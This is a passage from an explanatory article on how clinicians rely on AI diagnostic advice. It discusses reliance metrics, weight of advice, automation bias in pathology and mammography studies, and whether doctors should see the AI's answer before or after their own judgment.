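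The ECG study, for example, scored 0.17 in *Calibrating Reliance* and 0.52 in *Under what influence*, which moved it from the lowest grade to the second highest. Missing confidence ratings may explain the gap. Campagner and colleagues describe such ratings for their knee MRI, X-ray and endoscopy studies but not for the ECG study. Their deference and bias figures for that study imply an AR of about 0.52 if half of the agreements count as successes, and about 0.13 if none do.

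A further measure, "appropriate influence", corrects AR for luck:

$$\text{Appropriate influence} = 1 - \frac{1 - AR}{1 - E[AR]}$$

Here E[AR] is the score that chance would produce if the doctor's and the machine's judgments were independent. A positive value means that doctors did better than chance. The calculation assumes that confidence always changes and is equally likely to rise or fall. But people often leave a rating unchanged, which lowers AR but not E[AR]. The radiologists in the knee MRI study scored −0.59, and some of that shortfall may come from unchanged ratings rather than bad decisions.

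Cabitza and colleagues also use AR to predict how accurate doctors will be when they judge first and see the advice second. If the doctor alone has accuracy H and the machine has accuracy A, their estimate is

$$HA + [H(1-A) + (1-H)A] \times AR$$

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the bracket is the share of cases where they disagree. In this formula, AR should be the share of disagreements that the doctor settles correctly. For the invented doctor, that share is 180 of 340, or 53%, which gives a predicted accuracy of 76.1%, close to the actual 76.5%. But the published definition of AR covers all cases and includes the confidence rule. Under that definition, this doctor's AR could be from 18.5% to 84%, which would give predictions from 63% to 88%.

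### Who is probably right

To judge whether a doctor defers to the machine too often or too rarely, we need to know how often the machine is right when the two disagree. This is not the same as the machine's overall accuracy, because disagreements are an unrepresentative sample of cases.

On a yes-or-no question, a disagreement can arise in two ways. The machine is right and the doctor wrong with probability (1−H)A, if their errors are independent. The doctor is right and the machine wrong with probability H(1−A). So

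$$P(\text{machine right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{(1-H)A}{(1-H)A + H(1-A)}$$

For a doctor who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | Machine right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| 80% | 380 | 240 | 63% |
| 95% | 320 | 285 | 89% |

If the doctor and the machine are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. With the 80% machine, a doctor who knows nothing more about the case should accept the machine's answer, but will be wrong to do so more than a third of the time. With the 95% machine, accepting its answer is wrong only about one time in nine. The doctor's own accuracy also matters. A doctor who is right 90% of the time should usually keep their own answer when they disagree with the 80% machine, because the machine is right in only 31% of those cases.

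### What the doctor knows about the case

These are averages, but a doctor usually knows more about a particular case, such as whether the fracture is obvious or barely visible. The same formula works for a single case if H is the doctor's chance of being right about that patient and A is the machine's accuracy on similar images.

If a doctor is justifiably 95% sure of a diagnosis and a machine that is 80% accurate disagrees, the machine has only a 17% chance of being right. If the doctor is justifiably 55% sure, that chance is 77%. Doctors who judge their own certainty well should therefore keep their diagnosis in the first case and change it in the second, even though the machine's overall accuracy is the same. Overconfident doctors who follow this rule will keep their diagnosis too often because they overestimate their own chance of being right.

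How much a doctor should trust the advice also depends on whether it reports a lesion. In the endoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues describe, the simulated AI had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 75%. If a doctor is 70% sure that there is no lesion and the system marks one, the chance that the system is right is about 60%. If the doctor is 70% sure that there is a lesion and the system marks nothing, that chance is about 70%. The doctor should therefore trust this system more when it marks nothing than when it marks a lesion, a difference that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

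### When doctor and machine make the same mistakes

A blurred image may mislead both the doctor and the machine, so the convenient assumption that their errors are independent may not hold. However, *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites research finding that humans and AI models often make different kinds of errors. How much their errors overlap probably varies with the task.

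If c is the share of cases in which both are wrong, the chance that the machine is right in a disagreement becomes

$$\frac{1-H-c}{(1-H-c) + (1-A-c)}$$

If a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a machine in 80%, independent errors would coincide in 6% of cases, and the machine would be right in 63% of disagreements. In the invented example, errors coincide in 8% of cases, and the machine is right in 220 of 340 disagreements, or 65%. If they coincided in 15% of cases, it would be right in 75% of disagreements. Shared errors don't produce disagreements, so more overlap removes equal numbers of disagreements in which the doctor is right and in which the machine is right. Because the machine makes fewer errors, the disagreements in which it is wrong shrink by a larger proportion. If the doctor were more accurate, more overlap would instead increase the share of disagreements in which the doctor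 is right.

When the doctor and the machine make more of the same errors, the machine is right in a larger share of their disagreements, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If their errors are independent, a doctor with 70% accuracy and a machine with 80% accuracy are right in 90% of the cases where they agree. If both are wrong in 15% of all cases, that share falls to 81%.

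### Good decisions and lucky ones

All the pattern-based measures judge a decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that people must decide before they know the outcome. A doctor who defers to a machine with an 89% chance of being right has decided well, even in the one case in nine where the machine is wrong and these measures count the decision as misuse.

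They also point out a contradiction in the usual definitions. If a person with a machine's help does worse than the machine alone, that suggests the person relies on it too little. But researchers who count errors in such studies often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance. The invented doctor shows a similar conflict, though in rates rather than error counts. The doctor's accuracy of 76.5%, against the machine's 80%, suggests too little reliance, but the older count gives an over-reliance rate of 53% and an under-reliance rate of only 16%.

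Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree, which is the same quantity as deference. They compare it with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A person relies on the machine too much if they follow it more often than this ideal decision-maker does. Campagner and colleagues object that this definition ignores the correct rejection of wrong advice. The objection is fair for the reliance level alone, but the ideal decision-maker rejects advice whenever the human answer is more likely to be right, and Guo and colleagues separately measure how well people choose which advice to reject.

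Lost performance can be split into two parts. "Reliance loss" comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and "discrimination loss" comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a perfect reader could settle all 340 of the invented disagreements correctly. The machine is right in 220 of them, but the doctor yields in only 120. Even if the machine were right in all 120, the doctor would still wrongly resist it in 100 others and settle only 240 correctly. The reliance loss is therefore 100 correct diagnoses. The doctor actually settles 180 correctly, so the discrimination loss is the remaining 60.

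This doctor has some ability to tell good advice from bad. If the doctor had yielded in 120 disagreements chosen at random, about 155 of all the disagreements would have been settled correctly, 25 fewer than the doctor managed. But yielding every time would have settled 220 correctly. Even an ideal decision-maker would make some mistakes, because some images do not contain enough information to settle the case. Researchers need data on individual cases to estimate how well such a decision-maker could do.

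Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoffs, so some errors can count for more than others. A doctor may reasonably follow advice that is probably wrong. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall, a radiologist should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above one in eleven, or about 9%. A radiologist who thinks a mammogram is normal should therefore act on a machine's warning even if it has only a 20% chance of being right. That decision would usually count as misuse in a table of reliance patterns.

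## How the machine's answer pulls the doctor's estimate

Reliance patterns are based on whether each judgment was right or wrong, so they don't show when a doctor moves only part of the way toward the machine's answer. This can happen whenever the answer is a number, such as the chance that a patient has cancer. The machine's answer can also affect how the doctor examines the case. A radiologist who sees that the machine has marked one part of a mammogram may look less carefully at the rest and miss evidence against the machine's answer.

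### The weight of advice

For numerical judgments, researchers usually calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, the machine's figure is 20%, and the pathologist settles on 32%. The estimate has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the machine's figure, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it. The weight is negative if the doctor moves away from the advice, and above 1 if the doctor moves past it. It is undefined if the initial estimate equals the advice, and a small change in the estimate can shift it a lot when the two are close. If the machine's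 figure had been 39%, moving one point toward it would have counted as complete adoption.

People usually move their estimates less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

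Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 British general practitioners descriptions of 20 hypothetical patients. The doctors estimated each patient's risk of colorectal cancer, saw the figure from an established risk calculator, and could then revise their estimate. The average gap between the doctors' estimates and the calculator's fell from 16.5 percentage points to 6.4 after revision. On average, doctors moved 54% of the way from their first estimate to the calculator's (a mean "weight of advice" of 0.54). Doctors who were less certain of their first estimate revised it more.

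The doctors rarely settled near the midpoint between their own estimate and the calculator's, although the mean weight was 0.54. They kept their own estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the calculator's in 27%, and only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. Other experiments show a different mixture of responses. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analyzed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response overall, although in some studies people more often rejected the advice. The mixture matters when the advice is badly wrong, because every patient gets an estimate with half of the machine's error if all the doctors compromise, whereas half of the patients get the whole error if half of the doctors copy the machine.

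The weight of advice can also be used to test whether doctors are prejudiced against machines. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate the chance that each of five patients would survive for two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half from another clinician. The average weight was 0.44 for those who believed it came from an algorithm and 0.31 for the others, which is the opposite of the prejudice that Cabitza reported. However, the two descriptions were not quite equal, because participants read that the algorithm had proved as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction, but were given no such assurance about the supposed colleague, who also belonged to a different profession.

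### Estimating tumor cells twice

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied how a real AI model influenced the estimates of people who work in pathology. Participants estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumor DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample that has too little and get a false negative, which can lead to the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree.

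The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the percentage in 20 images without the model, then repeated the task two weeks later with the model's predictions on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In both rounds, participants had only ten seconds per image for ten of the images.

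Rosbach and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict each assisted estimate from the participant's own earlier estimate and the machine's figure. The weights were 0.55 for the participant's estimate and 0.44 for the machine's. If a participant working alone had given two images the same estimate, but the machine's figure was 10 points higher for one, the assisted estimate for that image tended to be about 4.4 points higher.

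On average, the estimates were more accurate with the machine's answer. The mean error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

However, the machine did not improve decisions about which samples were suitable for testing. A common sequencing method requires at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, a participant whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the machine, while in 29 a participant switched from the wrong side to the correct one, again in agreement with the machine.

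An estimate can move closer to the truth and still lead to a wrong decision if it crosses the threshold for testing. Suppose the true figure is 27%, a pathologist working alone says 42%, and the machine's figure is 6%. If the pathologist moves halfway toward the machine's figure, the new estimate is 24%. The error shrinks from 15 points to 3, but the estimate is now below the threshold and wrongly rules out the test. Reducing the average error therefore doesn't necessarily reduce the number of wrong decisions, which is what a laboratory with a fixed threshold mostly cares about.

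The 38 overturned judgments are about 7% of the total, which Rosbach and colleagues call the rate of automation bias. This rate looks low partly because the total includes all the cases in which the machine was right or agreed with the participant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that counted only cases with deliberately wrong advice. Radiologists revised correct readings toward that advice in 33.9% of those cases.

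### When moving halfway is sensible

A weight of 0.44 on the machine's answer is not in itself evidence of bias. If a doctor and a machine are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best estimate is the average of the two, a weight of 0.5, because their errors partly cancel. For example, if each typically misses by 15 points, the average typically misses by about 10.6. The best weight on the machine's answer changes with their accuracy. It is 0.69 if the machine typically misses by 10 points and the doctor by 15, and 0.31 if those errors are reversed.

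Doctors also have to allow for errors they share with the machine, because treating its figure as independent confirmation counts the same misleading evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that professional radiologists made this mistake and also gave the AI's predictions too little weight. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same underweighting in a new experiment, where the AI gave recommendations in words instead of probabilities. People can therefore move toward a machine's answer but by less than they should.

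A pull toward predictions that deserved little weight would be better evidence of anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues looked for it by dividing the judgments according to whether the machine's figure or the participant's unaided estimate was closer to the truth. Participants gave the machine's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and still gave it 0.30 when it was further away. They could apparently recognize poor predictions to some extent, but not well enough to disregard them.

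Guo and colleagues' objection to judging decisions by their outcomes applies here too. To call the 0.30 an error, we would have to show that the participants had information they should have taken as a warning.

### The missing repeat reading

Rosbach's participants made their two estimates two weeks apart, and people who judge an image twice seldom give exactly the same answer. No group repeated the task without the machine, so it is unclear how much the estimates behind all of these weights would have changed anyway. In Pálfi's experiment, by contrast, doctors revised their estimate as soon as they saw the advice, so the advice is the obvious reason for the change.

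The regression does not solve this problem, because the machine's figure and both of the pathologist's estimates depend on the true percentage. An image full of tumor cells will tend to get high values from all three. The machine's figure also contains information about the truth that the first estimate lacks, so it helps to predict the second estimate even if the pathologist never sees the figure.

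An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true percentages vary between images with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that pathologists and the machine each make errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, independently of each other. The pathologists estimate every image twice and never see the machine's figures. The same regression would then give the machine these weights:

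| Judgments | Weight that Rosbach and colleagues found | No influence, new errors at each reading | No influence, errors half repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Machine closer to the truth | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Machine further from the truth | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

If pathologists made entirely new errors at each reading, most of the apparent anchoring could arise without any influence from the machine. The weight without influence would be zero only if they repeated each estimate exactly. Pathologists surely repeat some of their errors, since they will misread the same features of an image again, so the last column is probably more realistic than the one before it. The observed weights are well above those in the last column, and the fall in average error also suggests that participants used the machine's figures. But the true pull could be much smaller than 0.44.

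The same caution applies to the 38 overturned classifications. When the true percentage is close to 25%, a second unaided estimate could easily fall on the other side of that cutoff, and some of those changes would match the machine's mistake by coincidence.

Researchers can avoid this problem by showing different doctors the same case with different numbers. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, with 20 radiology residents and 15 invented breast cases. Each case had two versions, one with a risk estimate that matched the experts' view and one with an estimate 33 to 80 points away from that. Each resident saw one version, chosen at random. The ten early-stage residents chose the right management (such as a biopsy or routine screening) in 77.3% of cases with a matching estimate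 and 45.3% with a misleading one. The ten advanced residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%.

The findings in each pair of cases were identical, so the 32-point gap among early-stage residents must come from the AI's output or from chance, and chance is unlikely (p = 0.006). No resident judged a case without AI, so the gap combines the help from good estimates with the harm from bad ones. The residents read written descriptions instead of looking at images. The AI's number also came with a sentence interpreting it, and they may have followed the sentence more than the number.

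### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Under the ten-second limit, participants in the pathology experiment gave more weight to the machine's estimate (0.48, up from 0.41) and less to their own (0.50, down from 0.57). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring, presumably because people with little time to examine an image rely more on the number they are shown.

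That is plausible, but hurried estimates are also less consistent. Participants working alone made errors about 13% larger under the time limit. In the invented example where pathologists make new errors at each reading, increasing their errors by 13% raises the machine's weight from 0.42 to 0.47, even though nobody has seen its figures. Inconsistency could therefore account for much of the observed rise.

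There were 19 overturned classifications with time pressure and 19 without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 points with time pressure and 19.4 without, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But with only 19 widely scattered errors in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

To study experience and confidence, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

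$$\text{Reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{initial}|}{|\text{final} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final} - \text{initial}|}$$

This index averaged 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, so the most experienced participants would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. It also fell by 0.03 for each extra point of confidence that participants had reported, on a five-point scale, when working alone. The confidence result was at the threshold for significance (p = 0.050).

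The index does not account for the direction of a change, so it counts any difference between a participant's two estimates as reliance on the machine. A participant who goes from 40% to 60% when the machine's figure is 20% has moved away from the machine but still scores 0.33. If two unaided readings and the machine's figures were equally accurate and had independent errors, the index would average 0.5 even though the machine had no influence. Experienced pathologists could therefore score lower simply because they judge the same image more consistently, although they may well trust their own eyes more too. There is also little data on inexperienced pathologists, since only two participants had worked for less than five years.

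By contrast, each extra point of confidence during the assisted round was associated with an increase of 0.08 in the index. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI follow it more. It is just as likely that following the AI made participants more confident, because they rated their confidence after giving the estimate, and being close to the machine's answer gave them a reason to feel sure of their own.

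### Where the radiologist looks

A number on the screen can pull a doctor's estimate even if the doctor has examined the whole image, and marks on the image can also change what the doctor examines. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. Half of the women had cancer. With the AI, the radiologists spent longer looking at the area containing the cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) but fixed their gaze on less of the breast overall (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Total reading time hardly changed.

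Overall, this helped the radiologists better distinguish women with cancer from women without it. Gommers said in RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* that they seemed to adapt how they read to the AI's information. A narrower search is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but radiologists now look less at the rest of the breast, where any tumor the AI missed would be.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens then. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose a set in which the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 women without cancer. It was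 right about 26 other women with cancer and 6 without.

Of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, a typical reader found 10 alone (a median sensitivity of 71%) and 5 or 6 with the AI (39%). Most of the readers could see these cancers unaided, so the problem was not simply that the AI failed to help with difficult images. In aviation terms, the losses were errors of omission. Dratsch's mammography experiment, which Sánchez reviews, instead gave radiologists wrong ratings to follow.

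The readers' eye movements changed too, but only slightly. On the mammograms with missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues believe this reduced search left lesions undetected.

A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone. A reader can miss a tumor by never looking at it or by looking at it and judging it harmless, and the overall fixation rate does not distinguish the two. Some readers probably saw the suspicious area but dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which would mean the AI affected their judgment rather than their search. Separating these explanations would require data on whether, and for how long, each reader looked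 at the tumor before clearing the woman.

Hall also quotes the researchers as saying that eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because readers cannot tell from an unmarked image whether the AI missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the lack of a mark makes readers search less, it should do so in both cases. The study had only six mammograms that the AI correctly cleared, so it could easily have failed to detect the same change in them.

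On the 14 mammograms that the AI wrongly flagged, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI, whereas simply obeying it would have lowered their specificity. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks. Working alone, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall, but only two did so with the AI. The AI's low scores may have reassured them, since the highest of the three was 35 out of 100.

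The readers may simply have become less willing to recall women by the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. All ten used the AI in that round and, as in the pathology experiment, nobody repeated the task without it. A general change like this would probably have to be large to cause a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so the AI is still the more likely cause. But the fall may not measure the AI's effect exactly.

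The study is also a poor guide to how many more cancers a screening program would miss. The AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 mammograms, and 14 of the 20 women it had cleared had cancer. In ordinary screening, very few women cleared by a good system have cancer, so paying less attention to unmarked images is more reasonable than it was in this experiment. If an AI system missed 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those 10 fell from 71% to 39%, readers would miss about three more cancers. The program would have to weigh that loss against any extra cancers that readers found among the other 90.

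Showing more marks would have drawbacks, even though readers handled the false alarms well. AuntMinnie reports that the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Readers might also start to ignore the marks if there were many more of them. Taib and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to reduce missed cancers without adding marks, which would take a more accurate system and not just a lower threshold.

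## Seeing the machine's answer first or last

In the experiments on tissue images and mammograms, readers could see the machine's output while they examined the image. A simple way to weaken anchoring is to withhold the machine's answer until the doctor has recorded a judgment. The doctor then searches the whole image without marks to steer the search and reaches a judgment independent of the machine's. Any later disagreement is also more informative, because it comes from two separate readings.

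However, recording a judgment may also anchor doctors more strongly to their own view. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) lists several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision, including reluctance to waste effort already spent and a tendency to seek evidence for an existing view. It also cites research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret, even though the reversal had improved the outcome. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption.

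An ideal decision-maker would reach the same final judgment whether the machine's answer came first or last, because they would have the same image and the same advice either way. If equally skilled groups of doctors reach different judgments under the two orders, the order must have biased at least one group. To find out which order does more harm, researchers also need to know the right answers.

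### Thirty-three findings in every X-ray

Fogliato and colleagues tested the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI system that the company was considering using gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags with the X-ray. The other eight judged all 33 findings first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could change their answers.

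Fogliato and colleagues based their reference answers on earlier readings by 10 to 13 experts, counting a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it. They deliberately chose many X-rays on which the experts disagreed. These cases leave more room for anchoring, but their reference answers are less certain.

Readers who saw the AI's answer first accepted 71% of the flagged findings, and readers who made their own judgment first accepted 65%. The one-sided p-value was 0.07, which is significant only by the lenient threshold of 0.1 that the researchers had set.

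Findings close to the cutoff give better evidence that the flags influenced readers. The AI gave similar scores to findings just below the cutoff (55–59%) and just above it (60–65%), but flagged only the higher group. AI-first readers reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Human-first readers reported 25% and 40%, but they changed so few answers after seeing the flags that the flags can't explain much of this 15-point rise. The findings above the cutoff were probably easier to see. The flags' effect on AI-first readers is therefore closer to 13 points (their 28-point rise minus the human-first readers' 15) than to the full 28.

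Human-first readers revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They added a flagged finding 47 times and dropped an unflagged one 18 times. Together, these changes account for about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. The AI flagged 11% of all findings, so the 47 additions raised the readers' acceptance of flagged findings from roughly 61% to 65%. If the two groups were equally skilled, seeing the flags from the start raised acceptance by about ten percentage points.

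Clinicians in the ear disease experiment also gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's, yet they accepted 79% of the recommendations that contradicted them. Asking for an initial judgment therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to advice. The ear specialists gave a diagnosis for each image, whereas the veterinary radiologists had just worked through 33 questions, many about minor findings. The radiologists often spent little time on the AI's output, and may have thought most of the disagreements too trivial to reconsider.

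AI-first readers were 91% accurate overall, human-first readers 90% and the AI alone 94%. Only about 7% of the findings were present, so a reader who answered "absent" every time would have been 93% accurate.

A more useful comparison covers the findings on which the lead radiologist expected the least disagreement, since their reference answers are the most reliable:

| | AI-first | Human-first |
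|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

AI-first readers did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as they would if they anchored on its answer. But both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The four-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

If we take the figures at face value, AI-first reading gains two points when the advice is right and loses four when it is wrong. It therefore gains on average if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is 94% accurate, the expected gain is about 1.6 points.

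Seeing the flags first made little difference for findings that call for immediate care. Readers accepted 67% of these when they saw the flags first and 65% when they saw them last, compared with 76% and 65% for less urgent findings. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation. One plausible explanation is that readers examine an image more carefully for a dangerous condition.

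The order also affected when readers wanted a colleague's opinion. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, AI-first readers wanted one in 22% of cases and human-first readers in 9%. Radiologists who had already committed to an answer may have seen the disagreement as less reason for doubt. The rates varied greatly between individuals, though, and some never asked for a colleague's opinion.

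### Knee scans and heart tracings

In the 2023 paper that introduced reliance patterns, Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in two experiments with physicians. In one, 12 radiologists each read 240 knee MRI scans, half of them human-first and half AI-first. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs, with 21 readers assigned to human-first and 23 to AI-first. Both experiments used simulated AI, which was correct on 80% of the knee scans and 70% of the ECGs.

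The researchers also tested explanations. Half of the knee scans in each order came with a heat map of the areas most relevant to an AI model's output. The ECG readers gave a diagnosis after seeing the advice, then saw a written explanation and could revise their answer again. The table gives the accuracy of each group.

| Readers | No advice | Human-first | Human-first with explanation | AI-first | AI-first with explanation |
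|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, less expert | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, more expert | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

AI-first reading was significantly more accurate in both experiments, but the knee MRI result depends on whether the AI explained its answer. Without explanations, the radiologists' average accuracy was about 85% human-first and 84% AI-first. With explanations, it was 78% human-first and 85% AI-first. The knee study therefore gives no reason to prefer the AI-first order if the machine offers only a diagnosis.

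The less expert radiologists did worse when they made their own diagnosis first and then saw the machine's advice with a heat map than when they had no advice. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "white-box paradox" for the finding that explanations meant to make a system transparent can have no benefit or even do harm. The heat maps made radiologists more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. A map can make a mistaken diagnosis more persuasive by pointing to a plausible part of the knee.

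It is unclear why the maps did not cause the same harm when the advice came first. None of the differences between individual MRI conditions was statistically significant, and the less expert group had only four radiologists. Each radiologist also read different scans in each condition, so an unusually hard batch could have lowered some of the scores. In the ECG experiment, explanations made little difference in either order, even though the researchers had made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant.

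The order made a much larger difference to the ECG readers. Experts were 82% accurate when they saw the advice first and 68% when they saw it last, and for novices the gap was 20 points. Experts who saw the advice last gained only two points from it, which suggests they may have held on to their initial judgments too firmly.

The novices' 83% accuracy is almost implausibly high. The machine was right on 70% of the ECGs, so even novices who accepted all of its correct answers would have needed to get 43% of the remaining ECGs right to reach 83%. That is nearly the 45% that novices achieved overall without advice. They would have had to accept the machine's answer every time it was right and be almost unaffected by it when it was wrong.

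Cabitza and colleagues suggest that seeing another interpretation at the start may provoke a competitive response, or that the machine's answer may replace the doctor's gut feeling, leaving the doctor free to examine that answer more deliberately. The experiment tested neither idea, and a difference between the groups could also have contributed to the result. The researchers considered the groups equivalent in expertise, but the AI-first readers never recorded an unaided diagnosis, so nobody can check whether the groups were equally accurate to begin with. The knee experiment is stronger in this respect because every radiologist worked in both orders.

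The ECG experiment also began with five cases in which the machine's advice was correct. Cabitza and colleagues did this to avoid putting readers off the system, but it may have made readers more trusting. The advice was correct in only nine of the remaining 15 cases.

Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first reading when a hospital introduces a system, and again at regular intervals. Without recorded initial judgments, the hospital would not know how accurate its doctors are alone or how often they change a correct judgment to a wrong one after seeing the machine's answer.

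### Experiments that favor judging first

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the opposite result. Physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who received AI advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who received it with the clinical information, then those who received no advice. Physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also gained more from good advice that contradicted them, so the initial diagnosis did not stop them from changing their minds.

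Thinking aloud may have helped, because a physician who has to talk through the machine's reasoning cannot dismiss it after a quick look, as some of the veterinary radiologists seem to have done. The benefit of judging first may therefore depend on what the doctor does after seeing the advice.

The difficulty of the case may also matter. In *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos, sometimes before seeing the AI's answer and sometimes after. Judging first improved performance on medium-difficulty cases but could reduce it on hard ones, while seeing the AI's answer from the start risked automation bias on simpler ones. The proposed explanation is that experts, especially senior ones, resist being contradicted by a machine because it threatens their professional identity.

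This makes it hard to set a single rule, because doctors are most likely to need help with hard cases. Their resistance does not have to involve identity, however. A doctor who has worked for a long time on a difficult video is also more committed to the answer and may remember more evidence for it.

Radiologists have faced the same choice with older detection software. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls a system a "concurrent reader" if the radiologist sees its results while interpreting the scan, and a "second reader" if the results appear afterward. According to the guide, several studies found that concurrent reading was faster, with only minimally poorer performance. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a systematic review of research on lung nodules,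 found only two studies that compared the two orders. Sensitivity was about two percentage points higher when the AI's results came second, but reading took longer.

In the veterinary study, readers who judged each X-ray before seeing the AI's answer took an average of 191 seconds, compared with 189 for those who saw the answer first. But individual readers' times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The readers who judged first gave the AI a lower rating for increasing their speed, 2.5 out of 7 compared with 4.2 from those who saw its answer first.

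### A language model's first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the two orders with a language model, which can discuss a case as well as suggest a diagnosis. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they proposed three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and recommended up to three next steps. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

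The system was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could use it from the beginning. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. In both groups, the system could compare the physician's views with its own answers, and the physician could ask it questions.

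The AI-first group scored 85% on average, and the human-first group scored 82%. The human-first group's initial answers, which served as the baseline, scored 75%. The model alone scored 87%. Some of the human-first group's improvement could have come from reconsidering the case, since no group took a second look without AI.

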